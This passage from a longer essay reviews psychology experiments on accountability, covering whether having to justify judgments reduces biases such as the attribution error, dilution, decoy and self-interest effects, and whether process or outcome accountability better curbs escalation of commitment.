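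Most psychologists explain this error as an incomplete correction. As *Judgeability Concerns* (Corneille, Leyens and colleagues, 1999) summarizes it, readers form an impression of the writer from the essay almost automatically, then have to adjust it for the fact that the writer had no choice. The adjustment takes more effort than the impression, so many people don't finish it. Accountability is therefore a promising way to fix the error, since readers already know the writer had no choice and only have to think about it for longer.

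Tetlock found that accountability reduced the error. As in the murder trial experiment, it did so only when people learned before reading the essay that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer.

Corneille and colleagues nevertheless found evidence suggesting that accountability may change what people are willing to say. They told 80 students about someone who had been made to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing coal mines, but did not show them the essay. They invited the students to circle the middle of the scale if they could not judge the writer's real opinion. In some conditions, the study was described in a way that made the topic seem to fit it (for example, as a personality study for euthanasia or a sociological one for the mines). In those conditions, 11 of the 20 accountable students declined to judge, compared with 2 of the 20 unaccountable students.

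Declining was the right response, since the students knew almost nothing about the writer. But they may have declined because they realized this, or because they had a hunch and did not want to explain it to a research director on tape. Corneille and colleagues argue that people express a judgment only as far as they feel entitled to. The researchers announced accountability at the start in every accountable condition, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The participants Tetlock informed late could have toned down their judgments of the writer just as easily as those he informed early, but they didn't.

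Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, studied overconfidence. They showed participants the answers that real people had given to 16 items from a personality questionnaire. The participants then predicted how each person had answered other items and said how confident they were. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of 50 predictions should get about 40 right. If she gets only 30 right, she is overconfident.

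Participants who learned beforehand that they would have to justify their views made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence than the others. Again, learning this afterward made no difference. The accountable participants formed more complex impressions of the people they were judging, and Tetlock and Kim found that this complexity statistically accounted for the improvements in both accuracy and confidence.

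The improvement in accuracy is better evidence of a change in thinking than the improvement in calibration. An overconfident person can become better calibrated just by reporting less confidence, perhaps to avoid looking foolish in front of an interviewer, but that wouldn't help her predict more of a stranger's answers correctly.

### When irrelevant details count as evidence

In all three tasks, people erred by neglecting useful information. Tetlock and Boettger wanted to know what would happen if the information people might neglect was useless. They studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. Earlier research had shown that people make confident predictions about a student's grades when they know only how long he studies, but predict grades closer to the average when they also learn an irrelevant detail, such as how many plants he keeps.

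The experimenters asked 160 students to predict the grade point average of a student called Robert, on a scale where 4.0 is the top grade. They told participants that the average at Berkeley was about 3.0 and that they should predict 3.0 if they had no useful information. Some participants learned only that Robert studied 31 hours a week, and others only that he studied 3 hours.

A second set of participants received irrelevant details along with the study hours, such as that Robert's friends considered him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he described himself as cheerful, and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. A third set received relevant details that pointed the same way as the study hours. For example, the Robert who studied 31 hours found his courses extremely interesting. A fourth set received relevant details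 that pointed the other way, so the Robert who studied 31 hours found most of his courses boring.

Tetlock and Boettger chose as irrelevant details only those that at least 80 percent of raters in a pretest considered worthless for predicting grades. Another group of raters saw the details together and still considered them worthless. Tetlock and Boettger also checked that people did not see the details as signs of an average student, since that would have given participants a good reason to make predictions closer to 3.0.

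Half of the participants believed that nobody could trace their answers. The other half learned before seeing any evidence that researchers would interview them on tape about the information people use to form impressions. They did not know the interviewers' views. Everyone spent five minutes writing down thoughts about Robert before making a prediction. The same participants also read similarly constructed sets of information about a psychotherapy patient called David and judged how likely he was to be a child abuser. They used an 11-point scale with 6 as the average.

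The table shows how far the predictions fell from the average. Larger numbers mean more extreme predictions in either direction.

| Information | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, not accountable | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus details pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
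| Plus details pointing the other way | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant details moved grade predictions toward the average in both groups, but about twice as far among accountable participants. The predictions' distance from the average fell from 0.575 points to 0.315 (45 percent) for unaccountable participants and from 0.62 to 0.11 (82 percent) for accountable ones. An accountable participant who knew only that Robert studied 31 hours a week would typically have predicted a grade average of about 3.6, while one who also knew about the tennis and the cheerfulness would have predicted about 3.1.

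Accountable people also became worse at telling irrelevant information from real counterevidence. Unaccountable participants' judgments were 0.15 points from the average when they read evidence against their first impression of David, but 1.45 points away when they read irrelevant details, such as that he liked to tell jokes and had injured his back skiing. For accountable participants the distances were 0.25 and 0.45, so the irrelevant details affected their judgment nearly as much as the counterevidence did.

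The participants' written thoughts suggest how this happened. One participant thought Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness to mean he was superficial. A third reasoned that someone who played sports must have plenty of energy, which would help his grades. Each inference would be a respectable answer if an interviewer asked what the participant made of the detail.

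### Was it only caution?

People who expect an interview might also predict something close to the average because extreme predictions are embarrassing when wrong. In that case, the experiment would show a change in what people say that has little to do with irrelevant details.

If accountable participants had mainly been cautious about standing out, their predictions should have been closer to the average in every condition, including when they knew only how long Robert studied. But in that condition they were no closer to the average than unaccountable participants (0.62 against 0.575 points away). When the additional details supported the main evidence, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones, especially about David (3.65 against 2.65 points from the average).

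The complexity of people's thoughts followed a similar pattern. Accountable participants wrote more complex descriptions of Robert when they had irrelevant details about him (2.10 against 1.50), but not when they knew only his study hours (1.35 against 1.40). Among participants who had those details, more complex thinkers made predictions closer to the average, with a correlation of −.46 for both Robert and David. When the details supported the main evidence, more complex thinkers tended, if anything, to make more extreme predictions.

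But complexity explains only part of the extra dilution among accountable participants. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, the extra dilution became weaker but was still statistically significant for the grade predictions, and it narrowly missed significance for the child abuse predictions. They described the support for their explanation as moderate at most. Each combination of conditions had only ten people, and the same people did both tasks, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

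A more basic objection is that the participants may not have made a mistake. As the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out, people in ordinary conversation rarely mention things that have no bearing on the subject. A participant who reads that Robert plays tennis could reasonably assume that the experimenters told her this for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection themselves. They had told participants that the information might not be useful, but this probably did not remove the assumption. The accountability instruction may even have strengthened it, because someone who expects an interview about how people use information has a reason to use all of it.

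The objection applies less to a committee member reading a case file, because the file contains whatever people happened to send in and nobody vouches for its relevance. But a member who has to answer questions about the file might still feel he should have something to say about each page. Tetlock and Boettger suggested that the effect would vanish if the details were absurd enough, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter, because even a determined reader could not connect them to a student's grades. If they are right, the harm comes from details that seem as though they might matter.

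It is also unclear whether dilution makes predictions less accurate. Robert was fictional, so the predictions could not be checked against real grades. People's predictions are often too extreme, and a little dilution can correct this. In Ruscio's experiment, which used data from real people, participants were most accurate when they diluted their predictions by a moderate amount. Still, if 31 hours of study justifies a prediction of 3.6, it justifies the same prediction for a Robert who plays tennis. The judgments about Robert were therefore inconsistent, even if some of them would have been closer to the truth by luck.

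### Choosing the option that is easiest to defend

Accountability can also bias people when they are choosing between options rather than predicting facts. Suppose someone has two job offers. The first scores 83 out of 100 for interesting work and 34 out of 50 for promotion prospects, and the second scores 74 and 43. Neither is clearly better. She then gets a third offer that scores 71 and 43. She should ignore it, because it is worse than the second on interesting work and no better on promotion prospects. But adding an offer like this makes people more likely to choose the second job, apparently because they can now say it is clearly better than another offer. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

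The first experiment in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) used these jobs. The decoy resembled one job for some participants and the other job for the rest. Of the 23 people given no special instructions, 20 chose the job that resembled the decoy but was better, and none chose the decoy.

The evidence suggests that having to justify a choice does not help people see that the third offer is irrelevant. Connolly and colleagues report that in 1989 Itamar Simonson found a stronger decoy effect among accountable people, and that in 2006 Jerel Slaughter and coauthors found the effect only among accountable people. In Connolly and colleagues' own second experiment, with 242 participants, accountability did not reduce the effect and may have increased it.

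Someone who doesn't know her audience's views can still look for an argument that almost anyone would accept, such as "It beats the third job on interest and matches it on promotion." This argument is true, easy to say, and doesn't require her to explain how much promotion is worth compared with interesting work. She may have sincerely prepared for criticism and still have missed the objection that matters, that the third job has no bearing on the choice between the other two.

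Connolly and colleagues found that reminding some participants that they might regret their choice worked better. In the first experiment, only 24 of the 39 people who read this reminder chose the job that beat the decoy, which is not reliably more than half. The reminder also removed the effect in the second experiment. Connolly and colleagues suggest that people accept weaker reasons when they have to satisfy someone else than when they have to satisfy themselves. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. In the first experiment, the reminder did not significantly change how justifiable people considered the favored job compared with its rival (p = .27).

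We can learn little from these choices about whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say. A person might choose the second job because she has come to think it is better, or only because it is easier to explain. According to Connolly and colleagues, the earlier studies leave this question open.

In *The Effect of Accountability on Susceptibility to Decision Errors* (1992), Simonson and Peter Nye examined a wider range of mistakes. Accountability made people less likely to let sunk costs influence them, but it did not make them better at problems that require knowledge of statistics, such as recognizing that small samples give unreliable results. People who imagine justifying a decision by citing a sunk cost may realize how weak the reason sounds, but they can't anticipate an objection about sample size if they have never learned why it matters.

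The result on sunk costs can be reconciled with Fox and Staw's experiment, in which threatened administrators put more money into a failing policy. Those administrators had their own past decision to defend, while someone who is only choosing what to do next can drop a bad investment without admitting to a mistake.

Wanting a defensible choice can also make people avoid uncertainty more than they should. Tetlock and Mellers list aversion to risk and a rather indiscriminate aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds, among the harmful effects of accountability. A manager may choose a bet with known odds over a better one with unknown odds, because if she loses she can say that she understood the risk. If she lost the other bet, she would have to explain why she took it at all.

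### A rule that fits most of the results

Most of these results suggest that accountability helps when people err because they think too little about relevant evidence, but can harm judgment when the extra thought brings in irrelevant evidence or when the easiest choice to defend is not the best one. They also suggest that it does little for people who lack the knowledge to see their mistake. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) likewise set out to predict when accountability reduces a bias, does not affect it or makes it worse.

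Ruscio's experiment doesn't fit this rule well. He had 112 students predict how antisocial each of 100 men was from that man's scores on psychological scales, and analyzed the results of 106 students. Everyone saw two scales that predicted antisocial behavior fairly well. Some also saw two more such scales, and others also saw three or six scales that predicted it poorly. Half the students expected to justify their strategy to their peers in a taped discussion.

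Accountability had no detectable effect on the accuracy of students' predictions or on the weight they gave to each scale, although by the rule accountable students should have given more weight to the poor scales and made worse predictions. Students who saw poor scales did make worse predictions (an average correlation with the men's true scores of .34, against .42 for students who saw only good scales), but the difference was no larger among accountable students than among unaccountable ones.

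One explanation is that Ruscio told the students which scales were poor predictors, so they could easily justify ignoring them, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's participants had to decide for themselves whether tennis mattered. If so, this would be useful to organizations, which can often label weak evidence before asking people to justify their conclusions. But the labels had only a limited effect, since 19 of the 53 students who saw poor scales used a strategy that most resembled weighting all the scales equally.

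Ruscio asked the students to give a range for each man that they were 75 percent sure contained his true score. The typical student's ranges contained it only 38 percent of the time. Accountability reduced this overconfidence among students who saw only good scales, but not among those who also saw poor ones. If overconfidence comes from too little thought, it isn't obvious why a few poor scales should have canceled the benefit.

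Another experiment by Corneille and colleagues poses a harder problem, because it used nearly the same task as Tetlock's 1985 study. They gave 40 students the same essay against euthanasia and made clear that the writer had been required to take that side. Half the students believed the essay was written for a psychology seminar, as an exercise in using defense mechanisms such as denial and projection. The others believed it was written for a linguistics seminar, as an exercise in using figures of speech.

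The students then rated the writer's real attitude from 1 (completely against euthanasia) to 9 (not at all against it). In the linguistics version, accountability reduced the error, with accountable students averaging 3.9 and unaccountable ones 2.7. It did not reduce the error in the psychology version, where accountable students averaged 2.1 and unaccountable ones 2.4. If anything, accountable students in that version were slightly more convinced that the writer was sincere.

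Students in both versions knew that the writer had no choice, and thinking more about that fact would have helped them. Accountable students in the psychology version seem to have thought about the essay instead. The more strongly they rated the essay as opposing euthanasia, the more strongly they believed that the writer opposed it (a correlation of .72). There was no such relationship in the linguistics version. The students probably saw an essay full of defense mechanisms, but not one full of metaphors, as good evidence about the writer's mind.

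Tetlock's participants in 1985 also had an essay whose writer had no choice, and accountability made them rely on it less. This weakens one defence of the rule, which is that the essay was irrelevant evidence and accountability led people to take it too seriously, as it did with the tennis in Tetlock and Boettger's study. With only ten students in each group, the difference between the two essay studies could be partly chance. If the difference is real, predicting whether accountability will help requires knowing both that people have neglected a relevant fact and whether they will look for their reasons in that fact or in something more persuasive.

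## Experiments on moral judgment and self-interest

Participants in the experiments on weighing evidence had no personal stake in whether a fictional student had good grades or a murder suspect went free. Outside the laboratory, people making moral judgments are often angry, fond of the person they are judging, or better off because of what that person did. Several experiments published between 1998 and 2022 suggested that accountability weakens the influence of such feelings and interests on judgment. In 2025, however, Lu and colleagues found no sign that it reduces the self-interest bias, the tendency to judge a wrongdoer more leniently when the wrong benefits oneself.

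### Anger, self-praise and liking

Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, studied whether anger about one event makes people judge another more harshly. Participants watched either a video clip meant to make them angry or a neutral one. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they judged people who had caused harm in fictional cases. Anonymous participants were more punitive if they had seen the anger clip. Participants who expected to justify their judgments felt just as angry, but their anger had less influence on the punishments they chose. The same psychologists later found that anger about a crime carried over in this way only when the criminal had gone unpunished.

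This error was fairly easy to correct through accountability. Someone preparing to explain a punishment has to look for reasons in the case, and a film about other people obviously isn't one. No one stood to gain from a harsh or lenient verdict, either.

In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues studied how people judge their own work, a judgment in which they have a stake. Undergraduates wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded it themselves. Before grading, some learned that they would have to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, supposedly a graduate student who had won prizes for writing and teaching. They did not know whether Becker would like the essay. The others expected their grades to stay confidential.

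Accountable students graded themselves lower than the others did. In the first experiment, with 77 students and a nine-step scale, the difference was small (6.31 against 6.82) and only borderline significant. In the second, with 82 students and an eleven-step scale, it was large. Accountable students gave themselves slightly less than a B on average, and the others slightly more than a B+.

The experimenters compared students' self-assigned grades with each other, not with an independent reader's grades, so they could not tell whether the accountable students' lower grades were more accurate or merely more modest. They acknowledged that their measure does not separate a change of opinion from a change in how people present themselves.

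One result from the second experiment makes modesty seem a likely explanation. For half of the students, Becker was a high school senior who played sports and hoped to go to college, rather than an expert. Accountability lowered grades for both audiences, and the effect did not differ reliably between them. According to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, an audience must be reasonably well informed to make people more self-critical. But people may want to avoid seeming conceited even to a teenager who knows little about essays.

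Konrad Bocian, one of Lu's coauthors, had already tested accountability on judgments of moral character. He and two colleagues studied the liking bias, the tendency to judge people as more moral because one likes them. They asked 376 people in Poland to facially express emotions such as surprise and happiness to a woman on a screen. Participants believed they were on a live video call, but they were watching a recording. The woman either returned their expressions or kept her face still. Participants then rated how likely she was to do various unethical things.

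Participants liked the woman much more when she returned their expressions. Those promised anonymity also rated her moral character 0.72 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those who expected to explain their judgments in a recorded interview, the difference was only 0.22 points, a statistically significant reduction (p = .014). Lu and colleagues say accountability eliminated the bias, which is a little too strong. The remaining difference was not significant (p = .111), but it was nearly a third as large as in the anonymous group, and an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

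At a summer school in 2022, Wojciszke, who worked on that experiment, concluded from this line of research that egocentric bias disappears under conditions that trigger rational thought, such as accountability. He also suggested that public disputes about morality might become more civilized if people had to give reasons for their positions.

### Taking risks with a client's money

Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau (2013) studied people who could profit at someone else's risk. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants made simulated investments for a client. Some risky options would probably make money for the participant but lose it for the client. Participants chose these options less often when they expected to explain to the experimenter how they had decided, but more often when they expected to explain the likely outcome.

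This is the most encouraging result about self-interest, but it doesn't necessarily show that people criticized their own reasoning. According to Self and colleagues, having to explain the process worked by making participants feel less powerful. An adviser who feels less free to do as he likes may choose the safer investment without thinking more carefully.

Participants could also easily guess that the experimenter would disapprove, even if the experimenter had said nothing. Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan point out in *Perilous and Unaccountable* that someone in this position breaks no official rule, because he has the authority to choose. But few people would want to tell a stranger that they had gambled with a client's savings for a share of the winnings.

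### Teaching people about the self-interest bias

People can also gain or lose from someone else's conduct. In a field experiment at a library, Bocian and Wojciszke recruited students who had overdue books. A librarian waived the fine for some of them, against the university's rules, and made the others pay. Students considered her decision more moral when she waived their fine than when she made them pay. In *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust*, Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke explain that people come to like a wrongdoer who benefits them, and that liking him makes them think he is more moral.

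Lu and colleagues first tested whether they could teach people to avoid this bias. In Study 1, 688 Americans typed out tongue twisters online. They believed that another person, the "decider," would then determine how much of a £1 bonus they and a second participant would each lose for their mistakes. Everyone was told that they had made mistakes 23.4 percent of the time and the other participant only 12.1 percent. The decider then either unfairly took £0.25 from them and £0.75 from the more accurate participant, or did the reverse. Both the decider and the other participant were fictitious.

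Participants rated how just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy the decider was, from 1 to 7. Half first read a short lesson on the self-interest bias, with instructions to judge people by whether their actions violate a norm such as fairness. Participants who did not read the lesson rated the unfair decider who favored them higher than the fair decider who did not (4.35 against 3.88). Those who read it rated the fair decider slightly higher (4.32 against 4.06), but this difference was not significant. The effect of the lesson was significant (p = .002).

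Lu and colleagues predicted that educated participants would consider the two deciders equally moral, which they count as the absence of bias. But an impartial judge would presumably think better of the person who decided fairly. The lesson removed a preference for the unfair decider without clearly creating one for the fair decider. Participants did have some reason to object even to the "fair" decision, since they had made about twice as many mistakes as the other person but lost three times as much money.

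The lesson also covered what the researchers considered a good judgment, and participants had to answer two questions about it before giving their ratings. In effect, they had an audience with known views on how to judge. Some may have corrected their opinion of the decider, while others may just have given the answer that fit the lesson.

### Four experiments on accountability

Lu and colleagues tested accountability in the next four experiments. The table shows the self-interest bias in each, averaged over all the groups. This bias is the difference between participants' mean ratings when the conduct benefited them and when it did not, on the same seven-point scale. The p-values show whether the bias varied reliably between the groups.

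| Study | Participants | Groups compared | Self-interest bias | Test of a difference in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 967 | Written justification, or anonymity | 0.20 | p = .206 |
| 3 | 644 | Recorded interview, or no mention of one | 0.37 | p = .744 |
| 4 | 628 | Interview, or interview about norms of justice | 0.39 | p = .574 |
| 5 | 641 | Interview about process, interview about outcome, or neither, each with or without the lesson | 0.37 | p = .891 (for all three factors together) |

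Study 2 repeated the tongue-twister game. At the outset, the researchers told accountable participants to expect questions about their impressions of others. Before these participants rated the decider, the researchers reminded them that they would have to justify their judgments. The control group was promised anonymous answers. Participants again preferred the unfair decider who favored them, and accountability made no significant difference.

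Study 3 replaced the game with short stories about people who did something wrong, such as a student who cheated in an exam or a member of parliament who took bribes. In one version of each story the wrongdoing served the participant's interests, and in the other it did not. The stories were a cleaner measure of bias than the game because the conduct was wrong in both versions. Accountable participants expected an experimenter to interview them online and record their answers. They were no less biased than the control group, and no harsher or more lenient overall.

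Everyone in Study 4 expected an interview, and half also learned that they would have to justify their judgments by social and ethical standards such as norms of justice. The bias in that half just missed statistical significance (3.33 against 3.02, p = .058), but it was not reliably smaller than in the other half. Although they had been told to expect an interview, participants were about as biased as those in Study 3. Study 4 had no unaccountable group, however, so it can't show whether accountability reduced the bias.

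Study 5 combined the lesson with two forms of accountability. Some participants expected to explain how they reached their judgments, and others expected to defend the accuracy of their judgments, which the researchers would compare with other people's. Lu and colleagues conclude that neither form reduced the bias. But the interaction test they report measures whether the effect of accountability on the bias depended on the lesson, so it doesn't directly test that conclusion. It could find no interaction even if accountability had reduced the bias equally with and without the lesson.

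These experiments could have missed a real reduction in the bias. Judging by the reported spread of the ratings, Study 3 had only a somewhat better than even chance of detecting an effect if accountability removed the bias completely, and about a one-in-five chance if it halved the bias. Study 2 had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the complete removal of a bias as large as the one in Study 1, but the bias in Study 2 was probably smaller, which would lower that chance. The best evidence against Wojciszke's claim that the bias disappears is therefore Study 4, where everyone expected an interview and the bias was still clear (p = .002), although accountability could still have reduced it.

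The lesson failed in Study 5 as well, although at least 95 percent of those who read it answered each question about it correctly. Lu and colleagues think this is because Study 1 included a fair decision for comparison, while everyone in the stories of Study 5 did something wrong. The ratings in Study 1 fit this explanation. The lesson lowered the unfair decider's rating by 0.29 points but raised the fair decider's by 0.44, so more than half of its effect came from people thinking better of someone whose fair decision had cost them money. In Study 5, the lesson told readers to ask whether a norm had been violated, but the answer was yes in both versions of a story, and the lesson didn't tell them how harsh to be.

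### Whether participants felt accountable

As far as the article reports, the participants in these studies learned nothing about the experimenter's opinions, and they knew before rating anyone that they would have to justify themselves. These are the two best-known conditions for preemptive self-criticism, but they were not enough to make people impartial. Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the participants did not really feel accountable.

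The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Such participants may feel anonymous, and may doubt that anyone will make them do an interview if their pay doesn't depend on it. Sedikides and colleagues found that anonymity can make accountability ineffective. In their third experiment, 150 students graded their own essays on an eleven-step scale. Those who expected to defend their grades under their own names gave themselves an average of 7.21. Those who expected to defend them anonymously in writing averaged 7.94, which was not reliably different from the 8.27 average of students who did not have to defend their grades.

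Anonymity may have affected the grades partly by making the students doubt that they were accountable. Of the 49 anonymous students who answered the question, 28 believed they would have to defend their grades, compared with 40 of the 45 who had to give their names. The difference in grades remained when the experimenters controlled for this belief. An online participant who expects a recorded conversation probably falls between these two groups, since the interviewer would hear her voice but might never learn her name.

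The grades students gave themselves fell even though Chris Becker had no power over them, which counts against another suggested explanation, that nothing would happen to participants who judged badly. In the fourth experiment by Sedikides and colleagues, the effect depended on whether the students expected Becker to judge them. Accountable students gave themselves 6.37 on average when they had heard that he was very judgmental and would record his impressions in a notebook, and 7.78 when they had heard that he was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression.

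A mild request can't fully explain why Lu and colleagues found no benefit from accountability. The researchers in their Study 2 may have sounded more like the relaxed Becker, since they said they wanted to hear participants' impressions in order to understand how people form opinions of others. But participants in Bocian's liking experiment heard almost the same introduction to their interview, and accountability reduced the bias there. In Lu's Study 5, the participants who had to defend the accuracy of their judgments knew that the researchers would evaluate them, and they showed no benefit either.

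Studies 3 and 5 may understate any effect of accountability, because their control groups also seem to have half expected an interview about their judgments, although nobody had mentioned one to them. At the end of both studies, participants rated how strongly they expected to explain their judgments to an experimenter, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely yes"), with 4 meaning that they were not sure. The control groups averaged 4.61 and 4.68, while the accountable groups averaged between 5.50 and 5.90.

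The control groups may also have first thought about an interview when they were asked about it, after they had made their judgments. Either way, this problem could only hide a difference between the groups. It doesn't explain why people who did expect an interview remained biased.

Lu and colleagues also point out that participants who expected an interview more strongly did not judge the wrongdoers differently (the correlation was −.04 in Study 3 and −.01 in Study 5). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if accountability corrected the bias, it would mainly make people who had benefited stricter, and including everyone else in the correlation would dilute that effect. A better test would check whether the gap in strictness between those who benefited and those who did not was smaller among people who strongly expected the interview.

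### Biases that people do not notice

Perhaps the participants did prepare to justify themselves but did not think of the right objection. Bocian and colleagues report that people are unaware of the self-interest bias because they leave out their own emotional reactions when they predict how they would judge someone. Suppose the building manager once moved a housing committee member's boiler repair to the front of the queue. The member may have come to think of the manager as a decent man. Before meeting the chair, the member rereads the tenant's letters and checks the plumber's log, but it doesn't occur to him that she might ask about his boiler.

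An experiment on a bias unrelated to self-interest also suggests that accountability does little to counter influences people don't notice. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, had thousands of people act as the selection committee for an imaginary academic honor society. Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants based on their grades, interview scores and letters of recommendation. The applications also included photographs, and people usually hold attractive applicants to a lower standard in this task.

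Some participants were warned beforehand that experts would review their decisions for errors. They favored attractive applicants about as much as people who received no warning (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the first sample and 0.004 in the second), and their decisions were no more accurate. With about 350 to 550 people in each group, the samples were large enough to rule out all but a small benefit. In separate surveys, nearly half of respondents had predicted that the warning would reduce the bias.

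The warning barely counts as accountability under the definition used here, because participants expected experts to check their decisions but did not expect to explain them. Axt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that having to justify the decisions might have worked better. The study is therefore good evidence about monitoring but only indirect evidence about justification.

The results for two of the other interventions suggest what was missing. Making people wait four seconds before each decision increased their accuracy but not their fairness toward less attractive applicants. Having them plan to ignore applicants' faces reduced the favoritism by about 0.2 standard deviations in both samples. This was the only one of the six interventions that told people where the bias came from. Four out of five participants believed that attractiveness had not affected their decisions, so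 a general warning about errors would have given them no reason to worry about the photographs.

Lack of awareness can't explain everything, though. Participants in Bocian's liking experiment probably did not realize that they trusted the woman on the screen because she had smiled back at them, but accountability still reduced their bias. The contrast fits poorly with Lu and colleagues' view that self-interest affects moral judgment largely through liking. If accountability weakens the influence of liking, it should also weaken the influence of a favor that works by making people like someone.

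### Finding reasons for a judgment already made

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation that could resolve this. According to Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model, people usually make moral judgments through quick feelings and look for reasons afterward. On this view, people who expect to justify a judgment will prepare a better defense of it without asking whether it is right. This resembles defensive bolstering, except that the commitment is a private feeling rather than a stated position. Advance notice would then help very little, because the feeling comes before any deliberation.

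How well expecting to justify a judgment reduces bias presumably depends on what reasons people can find. Someone who likes a stranger for returning her smile has almost nothing to tell an interviewer about the stranger's honesty, but someone who has received a favor can usually describe it as kindness or good judgment. In Study 2, participants who benefited from the unfair decision considered it fairer than participants who lost money considered the fair one. Those who benefited could therefore have sincerely told an interviewer that they trusted the decider because he was fair.

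This explanation fits the game better than it fits the stories. It is easy to argue about how to divide a £1 penalty, but harder to find a respectable reason for trusting a politician who takes bribes. The bias appeared in both the game and the stories. The ratings also don't show that anyone reasoned this way, because participants who never thought about the interview would have produced the same results. Testing the explanation would require a record of participants' reasons, like the lists of thoughts that Tetlock and colleagues collected, to see whether accountability made those reasons more one-sided.

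### Acting selfishly and judging a benefactor

Pitesa and Thau's investors also had something to gain, yet having to explain how they decided made them less selfish. One difference is that the investors were choosing what to do, while Lu's participants were judging what someone else had done. An investor who takes a risk for his own profit has to explain a decision that looks greedy. But a participant gains nothing by rating a decider generously, because the decider has already set the penalty, so she probably feels she has nothing to hide. Accountability may discourage people from taking advantage of others without making them better at seeing the faults of someone who has helped them.

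The favorable and unfavorable results differ in setting as well as in the kind of bias. The students who graded their essays and the Poles who watched the woman on the screen took part in a laboratory, while Lu's participants and those in the attractiveness study took part online. The failures could mean that self-interest is unusually resistant to accountability, or that accountability to a stranger online is weak. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by testing both the liking bias and the self-interest bias in the same laboratory, with participants who give their names and expect to meet the interviewer.

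Until someone does this, the favorable results don't justify relying on accountability to correct a conflict of interest. Most of those results concern feelings unrelated to the case, or selfishness that a listener would easily recognize. If the housing association knows that the manager did a member a favor, it has better reason to assign the case to someone else than to trust that the member will correct for the favor while preparing his reasons. If it doesn't know, the chair could ask every member about favors before the discussion. The question would make the member consider why he likes the manager, though he might still like him too much.

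## Justifying the process or answering for the outcome

An organization can hold people accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for how well it turns out (outcome accountability). For example, a member of a housing committee might have to justify how he reached his judgment, or answer for whether it survived an appeal.

Many psychologists came to think that process accountability was better than outcome accountability. One argument was that demanding good results gives people a reason to do well without telling them how. The psychologists Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared this demand to "simply shouting 'get a hit' to the batter" in a baseball game (quoted in Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). Another was that the stress of answering for results makes people cling to what they have already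 decided.

### Walking away from a failing project

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to stop putting more money into a losing project. The three that worked best were making a bad result less threatening to the decision maker, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and process accountability. People who had to answer for how they made their decisions committed less to the project, while people who had to answer for results tended to commit more.

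This fits Tetlock's model. Someone who answers only for results can look good only if the project recovers, so he has a reason to keep funding it. If he has to justify his reasoning instead, he can look good by noticing that the evidence has changed.

But Simonson and Staw did not measure how anyone reasoned, as Moser, Wolff and Soucek point out in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. Participants might have quit because the instructions confused them or because they wanted to escape an unpleasant situation. To find out, Moser and colleagues had students play a manager mentoring a trainee. Over eight stages, the students saw the titles of messages about the trainee, most of them bad news, and chose which to open. After each stage, they could keep, dismiss or transfer him.

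The analysis covered 76 students. Some learned that a committee had selected Mayer, and others learned that they had chosen him themselves. A third group had also chosen him, but expected to explain the quality of their decision process to a committee of experts. Students who had chosen Mayer and did not expect to explain themselves kept him longest.

The evidence that accountability made students give up sooner is weak. The main tests either pooled the accountable students with those who had not chosen Mayer, or rested on the assumption that the accountable group would fall between the other two. Such tests can reach significance largely because the two unaccountable groups differ from each other, and here they differed significantly (p = .03).

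The evidence about what the students read is better. Accountable students were less likely to favor good news about Mayer than unaccountable students who had chosen him (p < .01), mainly in the early stages. However, they were also instructed to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments, so they knew what the committee wanted to see. Those instructions may have influenced their reading as much as the prospect of explaining themselves.

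A more serious problem is that the original result has not replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated Simonson and Staw's comparison as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. In a second experiment with more participants and a stronger manipulation, they again found no effect of accountability. The basic tendency to escalate may also be less reliable than it once seemed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for the results of Staw's 1976 experiment on personal responsibility.

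Accountability might still help people abandon failing projects in some circumstances. In an earlier experiment, Moser, Wolff and Kraft (*The de-escalation of commitment*, 2013) found that people persisted less when they knew in advance that they would answer to an unknown audience. But the 1992 experiment is no longer a good reason to believe that asking about the process rather than the outcome is what helps.

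### Better judgment, or better in one respect

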